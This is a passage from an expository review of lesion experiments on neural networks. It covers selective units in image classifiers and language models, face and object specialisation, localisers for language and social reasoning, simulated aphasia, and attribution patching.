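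### Units that are selective and active

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared the units most useful to a decoder with the units the network itself relies on. They studied AlexNet, VGG-16 and two later networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a target class such as bookcases, they sorted each layer's units into four bands by how much more strongly they responded to that class than to others. They then divided each band into four by average activation, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

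They trained a separate decoder on each group. They also disabled each group in turn and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes.

The decoders worked best with units that responded either much more or much less to the target than to other classes. The lesions did the most harm when they disabled units that were both highly selective for the target and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, disabling this group made the correct class fall by nearly 300 places on average for pictures of bookcases. For pictures of the junco, a small bird, the fall did not exceed 60 places in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG-16. In the two later networks, some of the other groups also mattered.

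A unit that outputs zero for bookcases can help a decoder identify them, but setting that unit to zero does not change the network's response to a bookcase. Removing the unit might make the network mistake other objects for bookcases. This experiment would not detect such errors, because the score used only pictures of the target class. For the same reason, the experiment shows that the network uses the selective, active units to recognise bookcases, but not that it needs them less for other things.

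Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found weak effects because they ranked units by selectivity alone, which mixes very active units with nearly silent ones. The class selectivity index makes this problem worse because it inflates the scores of nearly silent units. High activity alone wasn't enough to make a group important in AlexNet or VGG-16, so removing more of the next layer's input doesn't fully explain the result. The result may still partly reflect selectivity, because the most active group in the top band may also have been the most selective. Hayne and colleagues measured selectivity as a difference between average activations, and only a very active unit can have a very large difference.

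The disagreement about single units has several causes. Averaging over classes explains the results from ImageNet and Places well, since a unit there can be vital to one class and barely affect overall accuracy. In networks with ten classes, redundancy and differences between layers probably matter more. None of these studies varied those factors one at a time in the same network, so it is unclear how much each contributes. A class selectivity index is still a poor guide to a unit's importance to the whole network. The evidence gives less support to the suggestion that selective units are harmful, since removing them usually lowers accuracy on the classes they prefer.

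### Separate filters for faces and objects

Even a large drop in accuracy on one class doesn't show much about specialisation for a whole task, such as recognising people. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, studied task specialisation in a VGG-16 network trained both to identify 1,714 people from their faces and to sort objects into 423 categories. The network's design didn't reserve any filters for either task.

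The researchers ranked the filters by the damage that disabling them did to each task, rather than by how strongly they responded to faces or objects. They treated the 20% of filters that mattered most for a task as specific to it, which in the last convolutional layer is about 102 of 512. Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, give the cost of losing these filters in the same network. Without the face filters, accuracy on faces fell from 92.54% to 30.45%. Without the object filters, accuracy on objects fell from 52.34% to 21.19%. (They state the cost for faces as 59.8 points, but their own accuracies differ by about 62.)

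Accuracy fell by twice as many percentage points for faces as for objects, but the losses are similar as a share of the original accuracy, at about 67% for faces and 60% for objects. After either lesion, the network still did better than guessing, which would give well under 1% on either task, so other filters must also have carried useful information.

Dobs and colleagues chose each group of units because removing it harmed a particular task, so the evidence for specialisation is that removing the group harmed that task much more than the other. They found that the network had largely separated the two tasks, most clearly in its last convolutional layer. It also separated other visual categories, to varying degrees.

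They argue that such separation can arise simply because it is a good way to solve both tasks, without any built-in preference for faces. In their other experiments, as Prince and colleagues note, networks trained only to categorise objects did badly at telling individual faces apart. This suggests that separation might help because features that distinguish a chair from a dog may be of little use for distinguishing two people.

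Dobs and colleagues ranked filters by lesion effect, so their result doesn't show that the face-specific filters are the ones that respond most to faces. Lado and Dobs later found only a weak match between rankings by lesion effect and by response to faces in this kind of network. Using a face localiser to choose the same number of filters might therefore select a different set, and disabling that set might reduce performance less.

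### Face, body, scene and word units without labels

Prince and colleagues chose units by their responses. Their version of AlexNet was trained without category labels, so it had no "dog" or "chair" output for a lesion to impair. They kept its weights fixed and trained a readout to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the activations of the last hidden layer. A penalty on the readout's weights pushed most of them close to zero, so each class depended on a small share of the units.

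With the network intact, the readout's five best guesses included the correct class for 61.5% of pictures. The researchers then set all the face units in seven layers to zero, without further training, and measured how this accuracy changed for each of the 1,000 classes. They did the same separately for the body, scene and word units, so that they could compare the pattern of gains and losses from each lesion.

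The profiles of the different lesions were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. General damage alone would have affected the same fragile classes each time and made the profiles similar. The correlation between the face and scene profiles was −0.21, so classes that lost more from one lesion tended slightly to lose less from the other.

Random noise could also produce unrelated profiles, so the researchers checked whether the losses were repeatable. They used half of the test pictures to find the ten classes that each lesion harmed most and the other half to measure the harm. Disabling the face units lowered accuracy on their ten classes by 53.2 points on average, while disabling the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten by 2.4 points. Disabling random groups with the same number of units in each layer caused damage that hardly varied between classes.

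ImageNet has no class for human faces, so the experiment didn't measure face recognition. The face lesion most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The body lesion impaired recognition of animals and clothing, and the scene lesion affected places and large objects. The word lesion affected padlocks, wallets and book jackets, as one might expect, but also insects. Prince and colleagues think this could be because ImageNet contains few words, or because thin-lined shapes such as insects' legs share features with letters.

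For each lesion, the researchers compared how strongly each class had activated the units beforehand with how much its accuracy changed. The average correlation was −0.57, so classes that had activated the units more tended to lose more accuracy. Activation accounted for about a third of the variation in these changes. The result was similar when the researchers disabled only the top 1% of face units in each layer, or only the face units in one late layer.

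This is compatible with the weak link between selectivity and importance in the 2018 experiments. Morcos and colleagues asked which units matter most to a network, while Prince and colleagues asked which classes a given group of units matters to. A group can matter mainly to the classes that activate it even if a less selective group matters more to the network as a whole.

The link may also be partly a product of the method. All the disabled units output zero when their summed input is negative, so setting a unit to zero changes nothing for pictures where its output was already zero. Prince and colleagues attribute the link partly to this design, in which only positive activations pass to the next layer. Repeating the lesions with each unit fixed at its mean activation would show how much the result depends on setting units to zero.

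The selective units in different layers also seem to work together, forming something like a route through the network for each kind of picture. When the researchers disabled the face units only in the first five of the seven layers, units in the sixth layer responded much less to faces, while their responses to other categories fell less. The same happened with the body, scene and word units.

### One feature space or several modules

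Prince and colleagues see the four groups as parts of one shared feature space, a single set of features that the network uses to distinguish all kinds of pictures, rather than as independent modules. They argue this mainly from how the features arise. The network had to tell each of 1.2 million photographs apart from the rest. What one unit learned depended on the whole range of photographs and on what the other units in its layer had already learned to detect. Some units came to respond to faces because faces look distinctive among natural photographs, but they learned to do so as part of the same task as the other units.

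A further experiment supports the view that face units are not an independent module. If they were, a network trained only on faces should learn similar features. Prince and colleagues trained such a network to identify 3,372 people and used it to predict how the human fusiform face area responds to ordinary photographs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the real responses, compared with 0.58 for the face units from the general network. The comparison is not entirely fair to the module hypothesis, because few of the photographs tested the ability to tell people apart, which is what the face network had learned to do. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that features from face training might do better on a test of that ability.

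Their account still has something in common with modules, because each class could depend on a small group of units even though the features came from a shared system. The readout worked with most of its weights near zero, and it was only 0.95 points less accurate than a readout without the penalty. In a fully distributed code, the readout for each class would need signals from the whole layer. The separate deficits also appeared with an ordinary readout, so the penalty didn't create them.

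The lesions cannot distinguish a shared feature space from independent modules, since both would produce separate deficits. The two differ in whether the face units would have learned the same features without the other pictures. As a next step, Prince and colleagues propose testing this by changing the training pictures and keeping everything else the same.

There is also reason not to infer function from a resemblance to the brain. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, used the activations of one AlexNet layer to predict the average response of one person's face area, once with unrestricted weights and once with a small number of positive weights. The two methods predicted the response to 1,000 new pictures about equally well.

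The researchers then disabled the 1% of units with the largest weights under each method, about 41 of the layer's 4,096. The two sets of losses across 1,000 classes correlated at only 0.149. With the restricted weights, the classes that lost most included trombones and balance beams, whose pictures often contain faces, while with the unrestricted weights they included container ships and poles. Two groups of units can therefore predict the face area equally well but have very different roles in the network.

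### Retraining a damaged network

In all these experiments, the researchers tested the network before it could adapt. Miao and Dobs studied what happens when it can learn again. They disabled the face filters, the object filters or both in the last convolutional layer of the network trained on faces and objects, and retrained the network on one task or both. In some runs, they disabled the filters only at the start of retraining, so the filters could recover. In others, they kept them disabled throughout.

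The network regained its original accuracy on every task included in the retraining, even when both groups of filters, up to 40% of the layer, stayed disabled. Performance declined only on a task that the researchers had left out.

When the filters could recover, the object filters became about as important for objects as before. The face filters regained more of their importance when the network was trained on both tasks than when it was trained only on faces. Miao and Dobs suggest that returning to the old filters is the quickest solution to a hard problem, while an easier problem allows more alternatives.

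If the face filters stayed disabled, some other part of the network had to take over their function. Disabling the object filters after retraining harmed object recognition about as much as it had in the original network, so Miao and Dobs infer that these filters had not switched to faces. But a filter could have taken on faces without giving up objects, and a more direct test would be to disable the object filters and measure accuracy on faces. The researchers did not identify the units that took over, so they could not say whether the network had formed a new group of specialised face units or spread the function more widely.

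Miao and Dobs conclude that the original units are "not strictly necessary". That is correct for a network that can relearn, but the trained network did need them. Its performance fell from 92.54% to 30.45% without them. This kind of specialisation depends on a network's particular weights, and the same design can solve the same tasks in other ways.

The evidence for functional specialisation in image networks is therefore strong for groups of units and weaker for single units. Networks can develop this specialisation in training without being instructed to separate faces, objects or scenes, and a localiser can find groups whose removal harms recognition of some classes much more than others. But the harm varies by degree and extends to dogs and seat belts, and Bau's scene units contribute to many classes. A face unit in such a network is best described as part of a group that matters more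 for faces, or for pictures that resemble them, than for most other things.

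## Lesions of language-selective units in language models

An image classifier has a separate output for each class, so researchers can easily see which classes a lesion affects. A language model performs every task through next-token probabilities, from grammar and arithmetic to questions about what other people believe, so it is harder to distinguish specialised damage from general damage. Disabling units that respond strongly to sentences badly damages a model's language, but disabling units selected for mathematics or social reasoning often does no more harm than disabling random units.

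### Early cases with single units

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) introduced the "sentiment neuron", the best-known early example. This unit emerged in a recurrent network trained to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. The network read text one character at a time, carrying its activations forward, and the unit came to indicate whether a review was positive or negative. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) explains that holding the unit at a positive or negative value made the network write reviews with the matching sentiment, so the unit influenced the output. But in a 2019 study, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the activations available to a sentiment classifier, and the classifier lost very little accuracy, evidently because other units carried enough of the same information.

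*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes units with a more precise role. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", a network has to retain the information that "keys" is plural while it processes "cabinet". In one recurrent network, units 776 and 988 stored whether the subject was singular or plural over such distances. Unit 1150 tracked the link between subject and verb, and was connected to the gates that control when the number units store or discard information. Decoding sentence structure from the activations identified unit 1150 and several other candidates, but the others had no clear interaction with the number units.

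*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) repeated the lesions in 20 networks. Every network had at least one unit whose removal significantly reduced accuracy when the subject and a later noun differed in number. The researchers could test every unit separately because each network had only about 1,300. A modern transformer has a hundred times as many, so a localiser is more attractive.

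### A localiser for language

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models contain a set of units specialised like the human language network. Neuroscientists find this network by looking for brain regions that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words, and the researchers used the same contrast in models. People with damage confined to these regions lose much of their language, but can often still do arithmetic and understand what others believe.

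Each model received 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, with every input cut to at most 12 tokens so that the lengths matched. A unit was one coordinate of a transformer layer's output, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer had 131,072 units. The study recorded each unit's activation at the last token and ranked the units by how much larger their activations were for sentences than for non-words, measured by the t-value from a Welch test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. The top 1% in a model of that size is 1,310 units.

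The selected units were then tested on four kinds of new material: ordinary sentences; scrambled sentences, which have real words but no grammar; "jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones such as "blay"; and scrambled jabberwocky, which has neither. The human language network responds most to ordinary sentences, least to scrambled jabberwocky, and at intermediate levels to the other two. The selected units showed a similar pattern on average, and random units did not. The selected units also responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters than to sentences.

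For the lesions, AlKhamissi and colleagues set the selected units to zero in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used three collections of language tasks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding, such as whether a review is positive. In each model they also disabled three random sets of the same size, drawn from the remaining units. Averaging their scores over the ten models and three collections gives:

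| Share of units disabled | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.125% | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.25% | 55.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.5% | 47.8% | 72.5% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 70.9% |

The smallest lesion, one unit in 800, lowered scores by 12 points when the units were language-selective and by less than half a point when they were chosen at random. AlKhamissi and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.8 and 0.1 standard deviations for these two lesions.

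Some models were much more fragile than others. Disabling 46 units in Gemma-2B lowered its average score from 69.7% to 45.4%, while disabling 163 units in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its average from 77.1% to 75.4%. With 1% of their language units disabled, four of the ten models scored within four points of chance (50%) on BLiMP. When prompted with "The quick brown fox", a Mistral model with language units disabled mostly repeated "fool", but with randomly chosen units disabled it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

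### Whether the damage is specific to language

These results show that the units are critical for language tasks. Calling them a language network also implies that they matter less for other tasks, which the experiment could not test because all three collections measure language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to test, since a model that cannot understand its input will fail at any task set in words, whatever other abilities it still has.

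Researchers could partly avoid this problem by giving the damaged model bare equations or computer code to continue. The selected units responded less to both, so if they are specialised for language, disabling them should impair the model less on these tasks than on continuing English sentences.

General damage is a serious possibility because a very small lesion can ruin a language model. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most across several languages in Qwen2.5-7B. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have given a perplexity of only about 150,000. Cui and colleagues chose weights by their importance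 in training, so their result doesn't apply directly to units chosen with a localiser. Still, it means that meaningless output after a small lesion is weak evidence of a specialised language system.

The first study's results suggest that the smaller lesions did not destroy all of the models' abilities. Scores fell gradually as the lesions grew, and they fell much more on some GLUE tasks than on others. Judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive were among the worst affected tasks, while scores on two tests of inference fell less. However, half of the models scored below 51% on GLUE even when intact, so their scores on some tasks may have had little room to fall.

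The random lesions were also a weak comparison. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not match the random units to the language units by layer or typical activation, although the language units were concentrated in particular layers. Transformers also tend to have a few coordinates with unusually large activations, and disabling one can do serious harm whatever it responds to. In Gemma-2B, disabling a random 0.5% of units lowered the score by less than a point, but disabling a random 1% lowered it by more than nine. With only three random sets, one that included a vital unit could explain the difference.

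The comparison may have been even less fair because a transformer's layers all add to the same running lists. A coordinate that distinguishes sentences from non-words after one layer will often still do so after the next, so the top 1% may contain the same coordinates in many successive layers. Disabling them all would repeatedly erase whatever later layers restored. Random units are scattered, so later layers are more likely to compensate for their loss. A stronger control would choose random coordinates and disable each one in the same series of layers as one of the language coordinates.

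### Mathematics and social reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localisers for two other brain networks. The "multiple demand" network responds more to hard problems than to easy ones. To look for something similar in language models, they compared 100 hard sums, using numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy sums, using numbers up to 20. The "theory of mind" network is active when people reason about what others think. For this network, they compared ten stories about someone who holds a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map.

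They disabled the top 1% of units from each localiser in ten models trained to follow instructions. The tests were a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions and ToMi, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object and the model has to say where a character thinks it is. AlKhamissi and colleagues found evidence of specialised units in only three models for mathematics and four for social reasoning. Averaged over all ten models, their scores are:

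| Test | Intact | Selected units disabled | Random units disabled | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% | 25% |
| Social reasoning | 64.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 50% |

On social reasoning, lesioning the selected units did no more harm on average than lesioning random ones. On mathematics, it did slightly more harm, but some models had little room to get worse. Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 24.8% before any lesion, no better than guessing.

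A lesion can seem more specific than it is when the model is tested only on questions about false beliefs. In Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, disabling the social units reduced accuracy on these questions from 51% to 18% but raised accuracy on questions about true beliefs from 86% to 98%. Random lesions had almost the same effect on both. In a true-belief question, the character saw the object move and knows its latest location, while in a false-belief question the character was absent and expects it to be in the old place. The damaged model seems to have favoured the latest location regardless of what the character had seen, much as the damaged four-unit network labelled everything "object".

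Two of the researchers, Badr AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf, then took part in a larger study with stronger controls. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used the same two kinds of contrast on 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. In each one, the researchers disabled the 1% of units with the highest activation in the localiser, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%, with 15 random draws per model. They used three tests of social reasoning and three of mathematics, two of which included pictures.

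Disabling the most active units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the control lesions did. On the written mathematics test, disabling the least active units lowered accuracy significantly more than either of the other lesions. On all three social tests, disabling the units from the mathematics localiser lowered accuracy more than disabling those from the social localiser. If each localiser had found units specialised for its own task, disabling the social units should have lowered accuracy more.

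Removing the least active units may have caused damage because of how the units were ranked. If the ranking took account of the sign, the lowest activations could have been large negative numbers, and setting them to zero would have been a substantial change. The mathematics units may have included some that a model needs for most tasks, like the components that Li and Subramani found to be important across several tasks.

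Jamaa and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the contrasts were too narrow. The mathematics localiser covered only addition and subtraction, so they propose adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For social reasoning, they propose adding a second localiser that compares 48 stories about physical or emotional pain with 48 versions without the pain, then keeping only the units that both localisers identify. The second explanation is that reasoning could depend on activations inside a layer, which looking only at the layer's output may miss.

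### Units that several grammatical rules share

The language localiser treats language as a single ability. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a narrower contrast to look for units involved in particular grammatical rules in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used the BLiMP benchmark, which covers 67 grammatical patterns, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". For each pattern, they selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the correct sentences compared with the incorrect ones.

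The choice of units was consistent. The units selected with each half of the pairs overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the pattern, compared with 1% by chance. When the researchers selected units with one half and tested the lesion on the other, accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points when they lesioned random units. The fall was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek.

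The difference between the effects of selective and random lesions shrank in two further tests. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues disabled 5% of units, performance fell by 15.17 points for selected units and 12.72 for random ones. When they replaced activations with an average instead of zero, it fell by 7.88 and 5.82 points, respectively. By their description, they took this average over all units in all layers, and in most of the models it was almost zero. The second test is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if each unit were held at its own mean.

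The researchers were most interested in which patterns had units in common. Three kinds of agreement stood out. The figures below show the average overlap between the units for one pattern and the units for another:

| Kind of agreement | With patterns of the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 69% | 22% | 8% |
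| Subject and verb ("the cats sleep") | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Pronoun and the word it refers to ("the girl saw herself") | 23% | 15% | 6% |

By contrast, patterns involving quantifiers, such as "every" and "most", shared almost no units. No unit in any model was among the selected 1% for all 67 patterns. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that these models have no general grammar units, but do represent agreement as a category. They found similar groupings for Russian and Chinese in the Gemma model. Across 57 languages, the units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more between languages with more similar grammar (rank correlation 0.46).

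Some of the shared units may respond to odd sentences in general. As a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another word, which changed the meaning without breaking a grammatical rule. The units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones overlapped 13% with the agreement units, not far below the 15% overlap between pronoun agreement and the other kinds of agreement.

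The evidence that different kinds of agreement share units comes from recordings of unit activity. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each lesion only on the pattern they had used to select its units, so it is unclear whether lesioning the units for subject-verb agreement would also harm pronoun agreement and spare quantifiers. They acknowledge that further interventions are needed to establish the role of the shared units.

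### Simulated aphasia

Brain damage can cause aphasia, a loss of language that takes several forms. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If one lesion of a language model produced the first pattern and another produced the second, that would be evidence that different units specialise in different aspects of language.

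*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two related models. OLMo is an ordinary transformer, while each layer of OLMoE has 64 small networks, called experts, and uses only eight of them for each token. The researchers trained copies of both models on transcripts from people with each form of aphasia and identified the units that contributed most to this training. They then damaged up to 2% of those units in the original models. They measured the effect with a text version of a clinical test that combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming in one score.

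The targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions soon led to similarly low scores, and both sets of units mattered for a similar range of grammatical patterns. In OLMoE, the two sets of experts had more distinct profiles, and the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster. But a faster fall in a combined score indicates a more severe deficit, not necessarily a different kind. Wang and colleagues' evidence for a difference in kind is mainly sample answers to the question "How are you today?"

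*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested more directly whether the two deficits can be separated. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise forms of aphasia in transcripts, with a separate class for "model scrambles", such as stray brackets and endless repetition, so that these would not count as aphasia. They then searched 11 models for sets of attention heads whose removal made the model sound aphasic when it told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target.

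For the same model and task, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total number of shared heads was three times that expected by chance. Single-head lesions that made an answer more like Broca's aphasia usually made it more like Wernicke's too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers describe the two types of aphasia as entangled.

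The type of aphasia also failed to carry over to other prompts. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 scored answers to new prompts, although they still damaged the models' language. The damage extended to general knowledge and history questions, where the typical lesion reduced the probability of the correct answer to about 40% of its previous value. The search had selected heads by their effect on one answer, so testing the lesions on that same answer made them look more specific than they were. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned about the same error in analyses of brain scans.

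The researchers had more success when they calculated the average difference between a model's activations for transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, and added it to the activations of an undamaged model. On new prompts, excluding scrambled answers, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type in 65% of cases for Broca's aphasia and 63% for Wernicke's. The models therefore seem to represent the difference between the two styles as a pattern across many coordinates, which doesn't require a separate group of heads for each style.

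Researchers also disagree about how closely damaged models resemble patients. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, scored 112,426 outputs from five damaged models for clinical symptoms and compared them with 6,000 samples of human speech. Every symptom they looked for appeared, and some lesions resembled one type of human aphasia more than another. But the models and the patients differed greatly in how many symptoms they had and which ones occurred together. Damage to attention and damage to the small networks in each layer produced reliably different mixtures of symptoms, so these two broad parts were specialised to some extent.

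Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, found a closer match in a narrower task. They added noise to one layer of a vision-language model at a time, varying the share of units affected and the strength of the noise. For 79.5% of 278 patients, at least one of the 4,000 combinations matched the complete pattern of naming errors. In a control experiment, they added noise only to the units that a localiser had identified as most engaged by picture naming. The match with patients was about the same, at 1.08 percentage points lower. Human-like errors therefore do not show that a lesion has hit units specialised for the task.

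### Why the localiser works better for language

Selective units were much easier to detect with the language localiser than with the social one. The language localiser compared 240 sentences with 240 strings of non-words, whereas the social localiser compared ten stories with ten very similar ones. With ten stories in each group, about 1% of units would have a t-value above 2.6 by chance, even if no unit had a real preference. A unit with a real but moderate preference, a d′ of 0.5, would typically have a t-value of only 1.1, so it would usually miss the top 1%. With 240 items in each group, the same unit would typically have a t-value of 5.5, well above the 2.3 that the top 1% would reach by chance.

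The mathematics localiser used 100 sums of each kind, so its failure is less likely to be due to too few examples. Its contrast may have been the bigger problem, because the harder sums also had longer numbers, and units that respond to long numbers don't necessarily help a model with algebra or geometry. The language localiser's contrast was closer to the ability being tested, since units that distinguish sentences from non-words are likely to be useful for predicting text.

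Damage was also easier to detect with the language tests than with the others. A language test can reveal almost any disruption, because the model learned to predict text and usually does it well when intact. Many of the models in the first study were already weak at the mathematics and social questions, so a modest specialised deficit would be hard to see, especially if random lesions also impaired the language processing those questions require.

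The two studies of mathematics and social reasoning may have reached different results partly because they scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers. Jamaa and colleagues had the model write its answer, so a lesion could lower the score by disrupting the model's ability to follow instructions or state a choice. This general damage would lower scores whichever group of units was lesioned, and could hide a smaller, specialised effect.

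The controls also differed. AlKhamissi and colleagues never disabled the units that ranked lowest in the language localiser, so we don't know whether the language result would hold up under the comparison that cast doubt on the mathematics result. Running all three localisers on the same models, with equal numbers of examples and the same scoring and control lesions, would show how much of the contrast between language and the other abilities is real.

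Which units count as language-selective can depend on how researchers rank them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English. When neurons were ranked by an attribution score, disabling the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but disabling the English neurons did not reliably harm English more than Chinese. When neurons were ranked by the strength of their response, disabling each set harmed its own language more in seven of nine models. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that a neuron can respond strongly to a language without the model depending on that neuron.

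## Choosing units by their effect on the output

A localiser ranks units by how differently they respond to two kinds of input, so a unit can rank first without influencing any answer. Researchers can avoid this by ranking units by their effect on the output. The direct way is to change one unit at a time and measure the effect on the answer, but a model with 24 billion parameters has over a million neurons in the small networks inside its layers. Attribution scores estimate all of these effects at once.

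### The attribution score

The researcher starts with two prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researcher also needs an answer measure, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". For each unit,

attribution score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient.

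The gradient is the rate at which the answer measure changes when a unit's activation changes slightly. Running the model on both prompts gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every unit. Multiplying a unit's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two prompts estimates the result of activation patching, a form of resampling in which the replacement activation comes from the other prompt.

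The four-unit network that labels pictures "face" or "object" shows how this differs from a selectivity index. Let the original input be a face, the altered input an object, and the answer measure the network's score, 2B + 2C − D:

| Unit | Activation for face | Activation for object | Difference | Gradient | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
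| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Unit A is perfectly selective for faces, but the readout ignores it, so its gradient and attribution score are both zero. The readout uses D, but D also scores zero because its activation is the same for both pictures. B and C score 2 each, even though disabling either one alone changes no answers, because the answer measure registers changes too small to alter the label.

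These estimates are exact because the network's score changes in proportion to each activation, which isn't true of most networks. Suppose a later unit multiplied B by 3 and cut off the result at 1. For a face, the result would be 3 before the cut-off, so a slight change in B would make no difference and its gradient would be zero. The gradient would therefore miss the effect of replacing B's activation with its value for an object, which would lower the later unit's output from 1 to 0. *AtP* (2024) describes many such misses in attention layers, where a small change may have no effect although a large one would redirect the attention. It greatly reduced them by calculating the change in attention directly and using the gradient only for what follows.

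Comparisons with activation patching show that the scores vary in accuracy. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the scores for connections between components explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Zhang and Wang's *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tested models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its attribution score.

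Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to a change. Correcting for this helped much less with neurons measured after their own activation function, which they attribute to the effects of such neurons being nearly proportional to the change. The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. A few bad estimates would matter little when comparing sets of a thousand neurons, but could mislead someone looking for the single most important neuron.

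### Four domains in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution scores to test whether language models separate abilities that depend on different networks in the human brain. It uses 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of problems with different answers. In one social task, for example, changing "won" to "lost" in "Ali just won the competition" changes Ali's feeling from joyful to sad.

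Han and colleagues used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the pairs it answered correctly in both versions, and dropped any task where these made up fewer than 60% of the pairs. Their units were neurons inside the small network in each layer, measured after the activation function, whereas the language localiser used coordinates of the layer's output. They scored every neuron at the last token before the answer, added up its scores over all the pairs in a task, and selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals. This gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

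Overlap between two tasks here means the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Random sets of the same size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains shared many more neurons than expected by chance.

Next came the lesions. Han and colleagues selected neurons with one task and tested the model on another, replacing those neurons' activations with the ones they had on the altered version of the test problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The results for each domain were:

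| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on same domain | Accuracy lost on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

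The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight would lower it to 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the effects on its own tasks and on other tasks did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.07).

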